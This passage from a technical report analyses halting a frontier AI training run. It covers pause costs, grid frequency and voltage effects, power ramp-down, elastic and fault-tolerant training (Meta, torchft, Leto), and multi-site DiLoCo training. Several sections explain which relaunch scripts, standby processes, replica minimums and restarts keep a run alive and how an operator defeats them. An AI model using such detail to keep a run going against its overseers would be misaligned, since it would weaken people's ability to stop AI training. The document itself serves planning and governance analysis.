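The 53 million dollars assumes that nothing else runs on the machines, and often something can. Once a job has released its servers, the scheduler can start others from the queue. Slurm, for example, can fill gaps with smaller or less urgent jobs in a process called backfilling. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it continued smaller training runs and evaluations. A rough formula for the cost of a pause is:

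cost = N × t × p × (1 − f × v)

N is the number of GPUs, t the length of the pause in hours, p the price per GPU-hour, f the share of GPUs moved to other work, and v the value of that work relative to the halted run. If 80% of the GPUs move to equally valuable work, the 11-day pause costs about $11 million. If that work is worth half as much, the pause costs about $32 million.

The full figure does apply when a run is held in memory, because the job still occupies every GPU, and when a pause is broad enough to cover most of the work that could replace the halted run. OpenAI's August measures partly fit the second case, as a significant number of workloads involving Astra had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure environments. The company reported great cost and delays to its research but gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much hardware stood idle.

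A halt costs money even when the developer owns the chips, because most of the expense is the purchase price and the hardware loses value whether or not anyone uses it. Idle machines use less electricity, and Slurm can power them down after a while. By default, it brings back at most 300 servers a minute, which helps prevent power surges. At that rate, 12,500 servers would take about 42 minutes to return, and each GPU would wait about 21 minutes on average. That adds up to 35,000 GPU-hours, or $70,000, ten times the cost of an average abrupt stop with four-minute saves.

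## What happens on the power grid when a large job stops at once?

When a large job stops suddenly, the chips' demand for electricity falls within seconds, but the power stations that supply them can take minutes to reduce their output. Until they do, supply exceeds demand, which raises the grid's frequency and voltage.

### Why the chips draw and shed power together

A GPU runs close to its maximum rated power during the forward and backward passes. While GPUs exchange gradients or wait for a checkpoint, they do little arithmetic, and their power draw can fall almost to the idle level. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia measured these swings on a large training job (*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, 2025).

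In an ordinary data center, millions of small jobs start and finish at different times, so their ups and downs in power largely cancel out. In synchronous training, all the chips compute and then wait almost in unison, so their dips add up. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, reports that Nvidia's widely used H100 GPU sheds 80% of its power almost instantly when it starts to communicate. For a job on 50,000 H100s, power would fall from 35 MW to 7 MW. In the power trace the study analyzed, the largest dips came about every 22 seconds, close to the length of Meta's average training step. Overlapping communication with the backward pass, as Meta does, makes the dips smaller, but most jobs still have a stretch at the end of each step when the chips only wait.

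When a job fails, power falls in the same way but stays low. In a job without replicas, one server crash is enough to cause this. The other chips drop to near-idle power within about one step, long before the scheduler ends the job. At the failure rates estimated for 100,000 GPUs, this would happen dozens of times a day, so a site that runs such jobs has to cope with abrupt stops even if no one orders them.

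### How much power disappears

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts a cluster of 200,000 GPUs at about 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per GPU. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Meta site with 83,000 GPUs in a 150 MW data center, or 1.8 kW per GPU. Both figures include the equipment around the GPUs, so a job on 100,000 GPUs accounts for 150 to 180 MW.

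Idle machines still use some of that. There are three ways to estimate how much a sudden stop removes:

- Doubling the figures for 50,000 H100s gives a drop of 56 MW from the GPUs alone.
- Meta's newer GPUs run at a limit of 1,020 W. If they also shed 80%, the drop is 82 MW.
- Jensen and colleagues say that large clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their whole load, which would be 120 to 171 MW.

The highest estimate assumes that nearly all of the site's power draw falls when the GPUs stop, which is unlikely because fans, pumps and network switches keep running for a while. The calculations below use a drop of about 100 MW, which is a reasonable middle figure.

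### What a sudden loss does to frequency and voltage

All the generators on an alternating-current grid spin in step. Their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is 60 Hz in North America. Steam, gas or water turns each generator, and the electrical load resists the turning. When load disappears, the force turning the generators stays the same for a moment, so they speed up and the frequency rises until control systems reduce the supply of fuel or steam.

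Voltage rises too, mostly near the lost load. Heavy current lowers the voltage along a line, so utilities use capacitor banks to raise it. If the current suddenly falls, the capacitors are still connected and push the voltage too high.

The best-documented large, sudden loss of load happened in Virginia, where many data centers are close together. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a protective device failed on a 230 kV power line. Automatic switches kept trying to restore the line, which caused six short faults in 82 seconds, and about 1,500 MW of data-center load left the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's main power grids, published the official account, *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025). It found that the data centers' own protection equipment had moved them to batteries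 and backup generators, and that the utility had disconnected none of the load.

Some of that equipment switched over after counting three disturbances within a minute. About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at the third fault and didn't return for hours, because staff had to switch it back by hand. The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. The voltage reached 1.07 times its nominal value, and operators disconnected capacitor banks to bring it down.

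On 22 July 2026 a much larger loss followed another fault on a 230 kV line in the same region. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) puts it at about 3,800 MW, the largest that PJM, the operator of the grid in Virginia and surrounding states, has experienced. This time, according to preliminary findings by Dominion, the local utility, 2,970 MW dropped off the grid first and another 1,099 MW about a minute later. Together these slightly exceed PJM's total. The first loss had raised the voltage, which caused more data centers to switch to backup power.

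That second stage is more worrying for anyone planning to stop a large job, because a sudden halt at one site could raise the local voltage enough to make its neighbours disconnect too. Nobody has reported this happening. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, told PJM's news service that the data centers were too sensitive and had disconnected too early.

Neither event began with a training job, and the computers probably kept running on backup power. The events are still good evidence of how the grid reacts, because a generator responds to lost load in the same way whatever the cause. If the frequency was close to 60 Hz beforehand, the rise per megawatt can be worked out from each event:

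β = lost load / rise in frequency

This gives about 32,000 MW per Hz for 2024 and 41,000 for 2026. At those rates, losing 100 MW of load would raise the frequency by about 0.003 Hz.

| Case | Load lost | Effect on frequency |
|---|---|---|
| One job on 100,000 GPUs (estimate) | About 100 MW | Rise of about 0.003 Hz |
| Virginia, July 2024 | About 1,500 MW | Peak of 60.047 Hz |
| Virginia, July 2026 | About 3,800 MW | Peak of 60.092 Hz |
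| Limit identified by the Texas grid operator, ERCOT | 2,000 to 2,600 MW | Could destabilize the whole Texas grid |

Jensen and colleagues give 59.9 to 60.1 Hz as the normal frequency range in the United States. The 2026 event therefore brought the frequency close to the upper limit, while stopping a single 100,000-GPU job would barely change it. Texas has a much smaller grid with few connections to its neighbours. PJM, by contrast, sent about 3,200 MW more to neighbouring grids within 30 seconds in July 2026.

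### Why regular swings worry grid engineers

Repeated swings in load can do more harm than a single drop of the same size. Power systems have natural frequencies at which they oscillate, and a load that rises and falls at one of these frequencies adds energy with every cycle, so even small swings can build up a large oscillation.

Choukse and colleagues describe several frequency ranges that fluctuations in power draw should avoid. Below 1 Hz, whole regions joined by long transmission lines can swing against each other. Between about 1 and 2.5 Hz, neighbouring generators can do the same. From about 7 Hz to above 100 Hz, the heavy parts of a turbine can twist against each other along their shared shaft, which may eventually crack the shaft.

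The measured power swings were strongest between 0.2 and 3 Hz. A 22-second training step repeats at 0.045 Hz, but abrupt changes in power also produce components at multiples of that frequency, and shorter dips within a step add further components. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also describes fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz during the high-power part of the cycle, which overlap with the range for turbine shafts.

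In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida set off grid oscillations that stopped only when operators shut the unit down. Choukse and colleagues, who identify the unit as the source, say the incident caused no serious disruption. They put the swing at about 200 MW, only about twice the estimated swing of a 100,000-GPU job. Jensen and colleagues instead attribute the incident to an oscillating load and say it damaged distant generators.

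There is less evidence about AI clusters themselves. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites monitoring reports that link data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz, but its own model of training power relies on assumptions because operators of the newest data centers have published few measurements. A NERC white paper nevertheless rates the swings "high likelihood, high impact", according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*.

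Halting a job ends the repeated swings in its power draw, so a quick stop may be the safer choice if the grid is already oscillating. Choukse and colleagues propose an automatic backstop that monitors for dangerous frequencies and first slows the chips. If that fails, it cuts power to some of the circuits, which stops the developer's job abruptly.

### What grid operators ask of large sites

Rules for large computing loads are still being developed. NERC (2026) says it issued its September 2025 alert on large loads because of load losses that planning studies had failed to predict. Replies to the alert showed that most utilities and grid operators lacked adequate procedures for computing sites. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a more urgent alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which lists seven "Essential Actions".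 NERC issued it because load reductions and oscillations that develop within seconds leave operators little or no time to react, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

Several of the seven actions are directly relevant to stopping a training run. Planners should find out how fast a site's load can rise and fall, in megawatts per minute, and whether the site trains AI models. Grid operators should set up direct communication with large computing sites, and utilities should install equipment that records how a site behaves during a disturbance. Utilities and grid operators had to report on their progress by 3 August, but they face no penalty if they don't take the actions.

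The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has ordered NERC to file its first binding standards for computing loads by 31 December 2026. NERC's draft rules would require owners and operators to register sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more. A 50 MW site can power about 33,000 GPUs at 1.5 kW each, so any site training a frontier model would almost certainly be covered.

Wharton expects ride-through requirements, which make loads stay connected during brief faults, to follow in 2027. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* reports that a NERC draft recommends ERCOT's existing ride-through rule as the starting point. Ride-through rules would address the Virginia events but not a deliberate halt. Limits on how fast a load may change are more relevant to a halt. Some utilities already impose such limits, and CAISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements* (2026) proposes them for sites on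 CAISO's California grid. CAISO is also considering limits on regular power swings.

### Keeping power up after the chips stop working

Choukse and colleagues compare three kinds of remedy: extra work created by software, controls built into the chip, and batteries. They designed all three mainly for the power dips within each training step, but these remedies can also make the drop in power more gradual when a job stops.

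The software approach gives the GPUs pointless calculations to do whenever their activity falls. Choukse and colleagues' version, Firefly, can keep a GPU at full power and slows training by less than 5%. However, it needs many ordinary processor cores to check each GPU's power every millisecond, and a fault in the extra work can crash the training program. Meta's simpler software runs all the time and yields the chip when the training program needs it. By itself, it can make each GPU draw nearly 800 W. Ardestani and colleagues report that it removed the power swings from training across a whole site and reduced performance by less than 3%.

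Firmware, the control software built into the chip, is better suited to an abrupt stop. On Nvidia's GB200, the operator can set a minimum power level, how fast power may rise and fall, and a stop delay, which is how long the chip holds the minimum after its work ends. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90% of rated power on their measured trace, energy use rose by 10.5%. A GPU's power could still vary by 20% of its rating, because the chip allows brief peaks of 110%. This method alone would not be enough if a utility allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW.

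Batteries in each rack absorb the surplus when the chips' power falls and return it when their power rises, so they waste little energy. Jensen and colleagues' prototype spread a sudden 80% drop over more than 30 seconds without any software control. It handled only 10 kW, so they had to calculate how the design would behave at the scale of a data center. Slow ramps need far larger batteries. If power falls steadily by ΔP over a time t, the battery has to absorb:

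E = ½ × ΔP × t

If a battery smooths a 100 MW drop into a steady decline in grid demand, it must absorb about 0.4 MWh over 30 seconds or 8.3 MWh over ten minutes. Choukse and colleagues conclude that batteries large enough to smooth job starts and stops may not be worth their cost, since these events are rare. They recommend combining smaller batteries with controls on the chips.

| Method | Main cost | If the training program dies | If someone cuts the site's power |
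|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work in software | Under 3% to 5% of training speed, and wasted energy | May end with it | No help |
| Chip firmware | About 10% more energy at the highest setting | Chip holds its minimum power, then ramps down | No help |
| Rack batteries | Equipment and space | Battery absorbs the drop until it is full | No help |

None of these methods helps when someone opens the main switch, because the grid then loses the whole load at once. Cutting the power in stages doesn't help much either if a single synchronous job is using the whole site. Meta's 150 MW site has 60 main switchboards that an operator could turn off one by one, but turning off the first would stall such a job, and the remaining chips would fall to near-idle power within seconds. To lower the load gradually, an operator has to stop the training first and keep the chips busy with other calculations while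 turning off the switchboards.

### How fast a planned halt can ramp down

Training can stop before the cluster's power draw falls. The chips can finish their last step, stop changing the weights and then run meaningless calculations while the power comes down. A limit on the ramp rate therefore delays when the machines become available, but not when training stops. The cluster can still draw a lot of power after training has ended, so it is harder to judge its activity from its electricity use.

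The length of the ramp depends on the drop and on how quickly generators can follow it:

t = ΔP / (n × r)

Here n is the number of generators that respond and r is how fast each can change its output. Jensen and colleagues give 10 to 20 MW a minute for a fast gas turbine. The ramp has to start as soon as the last step ends, because GPU power would otherwise fall then. It can overlap with the final save, which takes about two to four minutes.

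| Turbines following a 100 MW drop | Length of the ramp | Time added to the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 10 minutes | 1 to 8 minutes |
| 3 | About 1.7 to 3.3 minutes | At most about 1.3 minutes |
| 10 | 30 to 60 seconds | None |

Ramping power down over ten minutes with dummy calculations would use 8.3 MWh, the same amount the battery would have to absorb. That electricity would cost $830 at an assumed $100 per MWh. Keeping 100,000 GPUs occupied for those ten minutes could cost another $33,000, but only if other work is waiting for them.

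An operator can make the drop smaller by lowering the chips' power limit before the halt. At Meta, an automatic system gradually lowers power limits when electrical equipment nears its capacity, and training continues slightly more slowly. The operator can also notify the grid operator in advance, since utilities compare planned with actual use every 5 to 15 minutes and may penalize large differences. Notice is also useful before the restart because, according to Nvidia, generators can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

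On a large grid, many generators share a 100 MW drop, and the slight rise in frequency is harmless. A planned halt there needs no more than a minute or so of ramping, mainly to protect the local voltage. A cluster that runs on its own generators has no neighbouring grid to take the surplus. If three 50 MW turbines supply a 150 MW site, a sudden 100 MW drop removes two-thirds of their load. The turbines could shut down to prevent damage and cut power to the storage system while it is still writing the checkpoint. An operator on such a site has good reason to ramp down slowly even when the halt is urgent.

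Very large campuses cause the same problem on ordinary grids. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts AI training campuses at 300 MW to 10 GW, with 2 GW sites already partly in operation, and warns that some concentrate their load on a single substation. If one job used a whole 2 GW campus and shed 80% of its power, the grid would lose 1.6 GW of load, more than the Virginia grid lost in 2024 and not far below ERCOT's limit for Texas. With 20 fast turbines following the drop, the ramp would take four to eight minutes, about twice as long as saving the checkpoint.

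## Why can a run lose machines and keep training?

In an ordinary synchronous job, one crashed server stops every chip, and at the largest scale these stops can take up more than half of the run. Meta lost only 3% to 5% of its GPU time to failures at 32,000 GPUs. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes. A full restart took them up to 10 minutes, even after a lot of work to shorten it. The job would therefore train for only 8 minutes in every 18:

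effective training time = (18 − 10) / 18 = 44%

At $2 per GPU-hour, the lost time would cost about $2.7 million a day. The estimate depends heavily on the failure rate. Meta's 32,000-GPU job implies one failure every 50 minutes at this size, and the same calculation then gives 80% productive time. The calculation also leaves out the training that the job repeats after reloading a checkpoint, so the real percentage would be lower at either rate.

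Meta's answer was to make the job elastic, meaning that it can lose and regain machines while it trains.

### How a replica leaves and comes back

In Meta's design, a failure stops one replica, and the others keep training. The full-scale test used 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each, spread over four buildings. Within a replica, one broken GPU still halts all 8,192. Replicas exchange only their gradients in normal training.

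Nvidia's standard communication software runs such exchanges from the GPU, which is fast, but a GPU is poorly suited to decisions such as which connections to close. Meta wrote its own exchange, in which each server's ordinary processor controls which GPUs take part and the GPUs only move and add the data. If a neighbour in the ring disappears, the processor can drop it and build a smaller ring. If the GPU's own network card is faulty, the program on that GPU exits. In tests with 2 to 16 GPUs, Meta's exchange was never more than 7% slower than Nvidia's.

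A failure and recovery go like this:

1. A GPU stops responding, and after 60 seconds the system treats it as failed.
2. Each of the other replicas finishes the step, or retries it if its own gradient exchange was incomplete.
3. Every replica reports its next step number to a shared coordination service. The highest number counts as current, and any replica with a lower one has to catch up.
4. Meanwhile, the broken machine's replica gets a replacement and restarts all its programs, with random numbers in place of the weights.
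5. The restarted replica reports in, copies the current state from a healthy replica and rejoins the others.

The last step is the hardest because the healthy replicas don't wait. While they train on step n, the returning replica copies the weights and optimizer state from the end of step n − 1. It has no time to compute a gradient of its own, so it sends zeros:

g = g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₁ + 0

All 12 replicas apply the same total gradient to the same weights, so they are identical at the end of step n. The state after a step depends only on the state before it and the total gradient, so a replica that falls behind does not have to repeat the work it missed, as it would in most systems that replicate data.

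Copying from a running replica is safe because the weights don't change until the end of a step. Each healthy GPU writes its state to its server's main memory, and the returning GPUs fetch it from there without using the fast network that training needs. The copy usually takes less than one step, or about 20 seconds.

### What Meta measured

Salpekar and colleagues ran the full-scale test once, killing one of the 12 replicas and later letting it return.

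| Event | How long the whole job stalled | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| One replica killed | About 3 minutes | 60-second detection, repeated step, 45 seconds from power-smoothing software, 45 seconds from a bug |
| Training with 11 replicas | No stall | Each GPU worked as fast as before |
| Replica returned | About 100 seconds | Slow first step, and possibly a wait for the state to finish copying |

The stall of all 98,000 GPUs triggered the power-smoothing software.

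From this test, Salpekar and colleagues derive an effective training time of 80%. They assume that repairing a replica still takes 10 minutes, but that the whole job stalls for only three of them and runs on 11 replicas for the other seven:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The 80% is therefore a calculation based on one test. The stalls in that test added up to about 4 minutes 40 seconds, or about three minutes without the two 45-second delays. Meta had fixed the bug and found a remedy for the power-smoothing delay, but it had not repeated the test. With the measured stalls, the formula gives 72%. If failures came every 50 minutes, three-minute stalls would give 93%, compared with 80% for a rigid job, so the benefit would be smaller if Meta overestimated the failure rate.

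Losing replicas could also harm the model. With fewer of them, each step uses less data and the gradients are noisier. To check this, Salpekar and colleagues trained models with three billion active weights on 256 GPUs, using 500 billion tokens. In the harshest case they removed three replicas at once for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. The error fluctuated more but returned to the level of an undisturbed run, and results on four sets of test material showed the same pattern. Reducing the size of each update smoothed the fluctuations:

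η′ = η × √(healthy replicas / all replicas)

With 11 of 12 replicas, this makes each update about 4% smaller.

These comparisons are at equal amounts of training data, and a run with failures takes longer to get through the data. A larger limitation is that the comparisons used models with three billion active weights, while the model in the full-scale test had several trillion weights. Salpekar and colleagues argue that developers routinely choose training settings from small experiments. They also cite a statement by Google that training of its Gemini models continues on fewer chips after a local failure, though Google gave no details.

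### Other ways to shorten or avoid the stop

A rigid job can recover faster if replacements are already waiting. Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026), in *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, calculate how many spare machines a Meta cluster of 73,728 GPUs should have. The best arrangement leaves 8 of the 72 GPUs in each rack idle, along with 1.4% of all racks. The working GPUs run about 3% faster because they use the power that the idle ones leave free.

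Each failure still stops the whole job. Detecting it takes one minute, restarting takes six, and the job then repeats about two minutes of work on average. At the failure rates that Quirk and colleagues assume, a hardware fault would occur about every half-hour. They calculate that 68.5% of the cluster's GPU time would be productive. This figure counts idle spares as lost time and Meta's 80% doesn't, so the two aren't directly comparable. The 68.5% comes from formulas that agreed with a simulation to within 1%, but Quirk and colleagues did not test it on a real run.

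A run doesn't need spare machines when the program fails but the hardware still works. In *Leto*, a separate process on each server owns the memory that holds the weights and optimizer state, so both survive when the training process dies. A standby process with its connections already set up then continues the training. Leto also keeps extra coded data in main memory, which it can use to rebuild damaged parts of GPU memory, and it can finish an update that the failure interrupted.

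On clusters of 6 and 72 GPUs, the job regained its earlier progress in 6 to 19 seconds, at least 3.6 times as fast as with the best checkpointing system tested. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs with a failure every 10 minutes, effective training time stayed at 95% or more, but only if every failure left the hardware usable. *Leto* cites two figures for the share of failures that do: 22.7% in 19 large ByteDance jobs and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. At ByteDance's share, the simulated advantage over ordinary checkpointing would shrink to perhaps one or two percentage points. Failures that leave hardware unusable require a checkpoint and usually a spare machine.

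*Zero-I/O Fault Recovery for Sharded Deep Learning via Dynamic Framework Dependency Rebinding* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) covers a narrower case, a network fault between two training steps. Such a fault leaves the state in GPU memory intact, but the training program still points to the broken connection in dozens of places. Chen and Zhu's software rebuilds the connection and corrects those pointers without reading from storage. On 16 GPUs the repair took less than a second, and after ten faults in a row the weights exactly matched those of an undisturbed run.

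The software saved about 18 minutes per fault, mainly because the job didn't have to repeat five steps of 220 seconds each. A frontier run with 20-second steps would save far less. Faults in the middle of a step still require a restart from a checkpoint. On a newer version of PyTorch, the software failed in all three trials, while torchft, PyTorch's own tool for elastic training, succeeded in all three.

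Torchft uses replicas much as Meta's system does. PyTorch's *Fault Tolerant Llama* describes training a one-billion-weight model on 300 GPUs in 30 replicas without checkpoints, since a returning replica could copy the state from a healthy one. With a failure every minute for 19 hours, the job ran at 81.2% of its failure-free efficiency. With a failure every 15 seconds on average, this fell to 13.4%, but the model kept improving. The model's small size helped because its state was quick to copy, and the job had a five-second limit for detecting lost connections, compared with 60 seconds in Meta's system.

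| Design | How training continues | Largest test on real GPUs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's replicas | Healthy replicas train without the failed one | 98,000 GPUs, one failure | Effect on the model tested only on 256 GPUs |
| Torchft | Healthy replicas train without the failed one | 300 GPUs, about 2,100 failures | One-billion-weight model |
| *Leto* | Standby process takes over the surviving memory | 72 GPUs | Only faults that leave the hardware usable |
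| Chen and Zhu | Job rebuilds its connections and keeps its memory | 16 GPUs | Only network faults between steps |
| Spare machines | Whole job restarts on reserved machines | None (formulas and simulation) | Every failure stops the whole job |

### What losing machines does to each kind of job

Whether a job is rigid or elastic matters a lot to someone who wants to stop it. Disconnecting any server halts a rigid job until a replacement takes over. Quirk and colleagues estimate that this takes about seven minutes if a spare is ready. Without a spare, the job waits for a repair, which they assume takes 24 hours on average, unless the developer rearranges the job to run on fewer machines.

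An elastic job slows down instead. If k of its R replicas are healthy:

speed ≈ k / R

Losing a tenth of the replicas therefore slows training by about a tenth. Torchft can avoid this slowdown when losses are small. PyTorch's *Manager* describes a mode in which a fixed number of replicas train and the spares contribute zero gradients, so the job keeps its full speed until the spares run out.

The number of replicas affected matters much more than the number of machines lost. With eight GPUs per server, each of Meta's 12 replicas has 1,024 servers, and losing any one server stops its replica. The table shows the effect of losing servers before any replacements arrive.

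| Servers disconnected, out of 12,288 | Replicas stopped | Remaining speed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 92% |
| All 1,024 in one replica | 1 | 92% |
| 12 chosen at random | About 8 on average | About 35% |
| 12, one in each replica | 12 | 0% |

Disconnecting a twelfth of the cluster can slow the run by only a twelfth, but disconnecting 0.1% of it can halt the run. If every replica halts at once, the run also loses about 17 minutes of work on average, because it has to reload its saved state from remote storage.

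A partial loss is temporary because elastic systems replace what is missing. The torchft developers simulated failures by having Slurm cancel one replica's job, as an operator would to stop it. A script checked the cluster every five seconds and relaunched any missing replica. *Leto* reports tests in which a single training process received SIGKILL and its standby took over. To keep the run stopped, an operator has to turn off the relaunching software and any standby processes before cancelling every replica.

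### The minimum a job needs

An elastic job can also halt by itself if it loses too many replicas. In torchft, a program called the lighthouse tracks which replicas are healthy and decides which ones take part in each step. The developer sets the minimum number of replicas for a step. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchft.manager*, a replica updates its weights only if at least that many took part and no error occurred. Otherwise it discards the gradients and tries the step again.

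By default, a job below its minimum number of replicas retries indefinitely, so it may keep its chips occupied without advancing the model. The developer can set a limit after which the program fails with an error. A replica can also crash if the lighthouse takes longer than a set limit, 60 seconds by default, to settle the membership. PyTorch's *Assumptions and Recommendations* warns that such crashes can spread until most replicas are down.

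The same guidance recommends setting the minimum to at least a majority of replicas, mainly to prevent the run from splitting in two. If some replicas connected to one lighthouse and the rest to another, each group could keep training separately, producing two different models. When the minimum is a majority, at most one group can be large enough to continue. A high minimum also prevents updates based on very little data.

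A job that needs a majority of its 12 replicas (seven) to continue would still run at 58% of its normal speed after losing five, and would stop advancing after losing a sixth. A lower minimum makes the job much harder to stop by removing machines. In the torchft stress test, the developers set the minimum to one replica, and at times a single replica of ten GPUs trained alone. The error then spiked because each update used a thirtieth of the usual data.

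Salpekar and colleagues don't say how many replicas Meta's system needs to keep running, so nobody outside the company can work out how many it would have to lose before it halted. At least one complete replica has to keep the current state in memory, and losing a single GPU would stop that replica.

Torchft also depends on the lighthouse, which PyTorch describes as a single point of failure. Stopping it would halt the job even if every replica were healthy. PyTorch recommends running the lighthouse on its own machine with automatic restarts, so an operator who stops the job this way also has to disable those restarts.

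## What changes when one run spans several sites?

The largest runs no longer fit in one building, and some developers are connecting sites hundreds of miles apart. Sites with fast enough links can train together as one synchronous job. Sites with slower links can use low-communication training, in which each site trains alone for many steps and the sites combine results only occasionally. The training method largely determines whether stopping one site stops the run.

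### Buildings that train in step

Meta trains this way across nearby buildings that share one network. Each replica stays inside one building, so only gradients cross between buildings. This suits the network because, according to Salpekar and colleagues, the links between zones and between buildings can carry only about a third of the traffic the chips could send.

### Sites that train alone and then combine

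Google DeepMind published the best-known low-communication method, DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), in 2023. It uses two kinds of update. Inner updates are ordinary training steps within one site, and outer updates combine the work of all the sites. One round goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ_start.
2. Each site trains on its own share of the data for H steps, using AdamW.
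3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference is its outer gradient.
4. The sites average their outer gradients, and an outer optimizer uses the average to update the starting weights.
5. Every site receives the updated weights and begins the next round.

With M sites, the arithmetic for the outer update is:

Δₘ = θ_start − θₘ

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

b ← μb + Δ

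θ_new = θ_start − η(Δ + μb)

Here b is the momentum, a running total of past outer gradients, μ sets how quickly the old ones fade, and η sets the size of the update. If μ is 0 and η is 1, the outer update averages the sites' weights. For example, if a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites change it to 0.90 and 0.94, the new value is 0.92. Momentum moves the weight further if earlier rounds pushed it in the same direction.

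Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, tested this with eight groups of chips that exchanged results every 500 steps. Their main test used a model with 150 million weights, already trained for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way. DiLoCo reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.02, against 15.30 for synchronous training with the same computing power and data. Perplexity was 2.9% higher when the groups exchanged results every 1,000 steps than when they did so every 50.

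Two later versions of DiLoCo removed much of the waiting. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments that the sites exchange one at a time while they continue training. It also rounds the exchanged numbers to four bits each. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) lets each site continue even if the others don't respond. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* also overlaps part of the exchange with training and is more robust to failures than the original DiLoCo.

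### How much data has to cross

Suppose two sites train a model with two trillion weights and exchange two bytes per weight, or 4 TB. In synchronous training they do this every step, so with a 20-second step the link between them has to carry 200 GB per second. If they exchange results only every 100 steps, they have 2,000 seconds to send the 4 TB, and 2 GB per second is enough.

| Exchange between two sites | Data | Time available | Rate needed |
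|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 4 TB | 20 seconds | 200 GB/s (1,600 Gbit/s) |
| Every 100 steps | 4 TB | 2,000 seconds | 2 GB/s (16 Gbit/s) |
| Every 100 steps, four bits per weight | 1 TB | 2,000 seconds | 0.5 GB/s (4 Gbit/s) |
| Every 24 steps, four bits per weight | 1 TB | 480 seconds | 2.1 GB/s (17 Gbit/s) |

These rates assume that the sites keep training during the exchange. If they stopped to wait for 4 TB to cross a 2 GB/s link, they would spend half their time idle. Adding sites also increases the traffic from each one. When n sites pass data around a ring, each sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the exchange, which is 1.75 times as much for eight sites as for two.

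Google researchers Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-weight model on eight groups of chips spread across the United States, connected by links that carried 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The run was about as fast as with all the chips in one data center. *Decoupled DiLoCo* reports that conventional training was more than 20 times slower, but calls this comparison somewhat contrived because a large synchronous run would reserve more bandwidth in advance.

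Two distant sites could train synchronously if their owner paid for dedicated fibre links. A signal crosses 700 miles of optical fibre in about 6 milliseconds, a tiny fraction of a 20-second training step, and dedicated fibre can carry 1,600 Gbit/s. An outsider therefore can't tell from the sites' locations alone whether they train synchronously.

### What developers have disclosed

Google stated in its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models that it trained Gemini Ultra synchronously across several data centers, but it didn't say how far apart they were. That is the clearest public statement that a frontier run has spanned more than one site.

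Microsoft has described the links between its sites in more detail than the training runs that use them. In 2025 it connected its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, with a dedicated fibre network. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job", and Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, describes chips that all need to update the model at the same time. This sounds like synchronous training across the two sites, but Microsoft doesn't name any model that it or a customer trained that way. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) also says that the network lets the company assign pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation to different places, so the sites could contribute to "one job" by doing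 different parts of it.

For GPT-6 Astra, Axios mentions only OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas, which leaves open whether other sites did supporting work.

Whether any frontier model has used low-communication training is a matter of inference. Google tested Decoupled DiLoCo on variants of Gemma 4, its family of openly released models, and has not connected it to a Gemini model. The openly documented runs are much smaller than frontier ones:

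| Run | Largest model | How the chips were divided |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (2023) | 400 million weights | Eight groups in the main tests |
| Streaming DiLoCo (2025) | 4 billion weights | Two groups |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion weights | Eight groups in four US regions |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion weights | Separate participants connected over the internet |

Covenant-72B, which Douillard, Rush and colleagues cite, is still less than 4% of the size of Meta's two-trillion-weight model. The evidence on quality is good at small scale. With nine billion weights, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, against 67.8 and 56.2 for conventional training. The paper also acknowledges a 2025 study in which other researchers' version of DiLoCo did worse than conventional training. Nobody has published a comparison at a trillion weights.

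### If one site halts, what do the others do?

Halting one site stops a rigid synchronous job at every site, as losing a single server does. Meta's elastic design would instead continue without the missing replicas. If each of the four buildings in Meta's full-scale test held three of the 12 replicas, the job would run at 75% of its full speed after losing one building.

A broken link differs from a halted site because the chips on both sides still work. If a break split a run of 12 replicas into connected groups of nine and three, PyTorch's majority rule for elastic jobs would let the nine continue and make the three wait. If it left six on each side, neither would have a majority and the whole run would stall.

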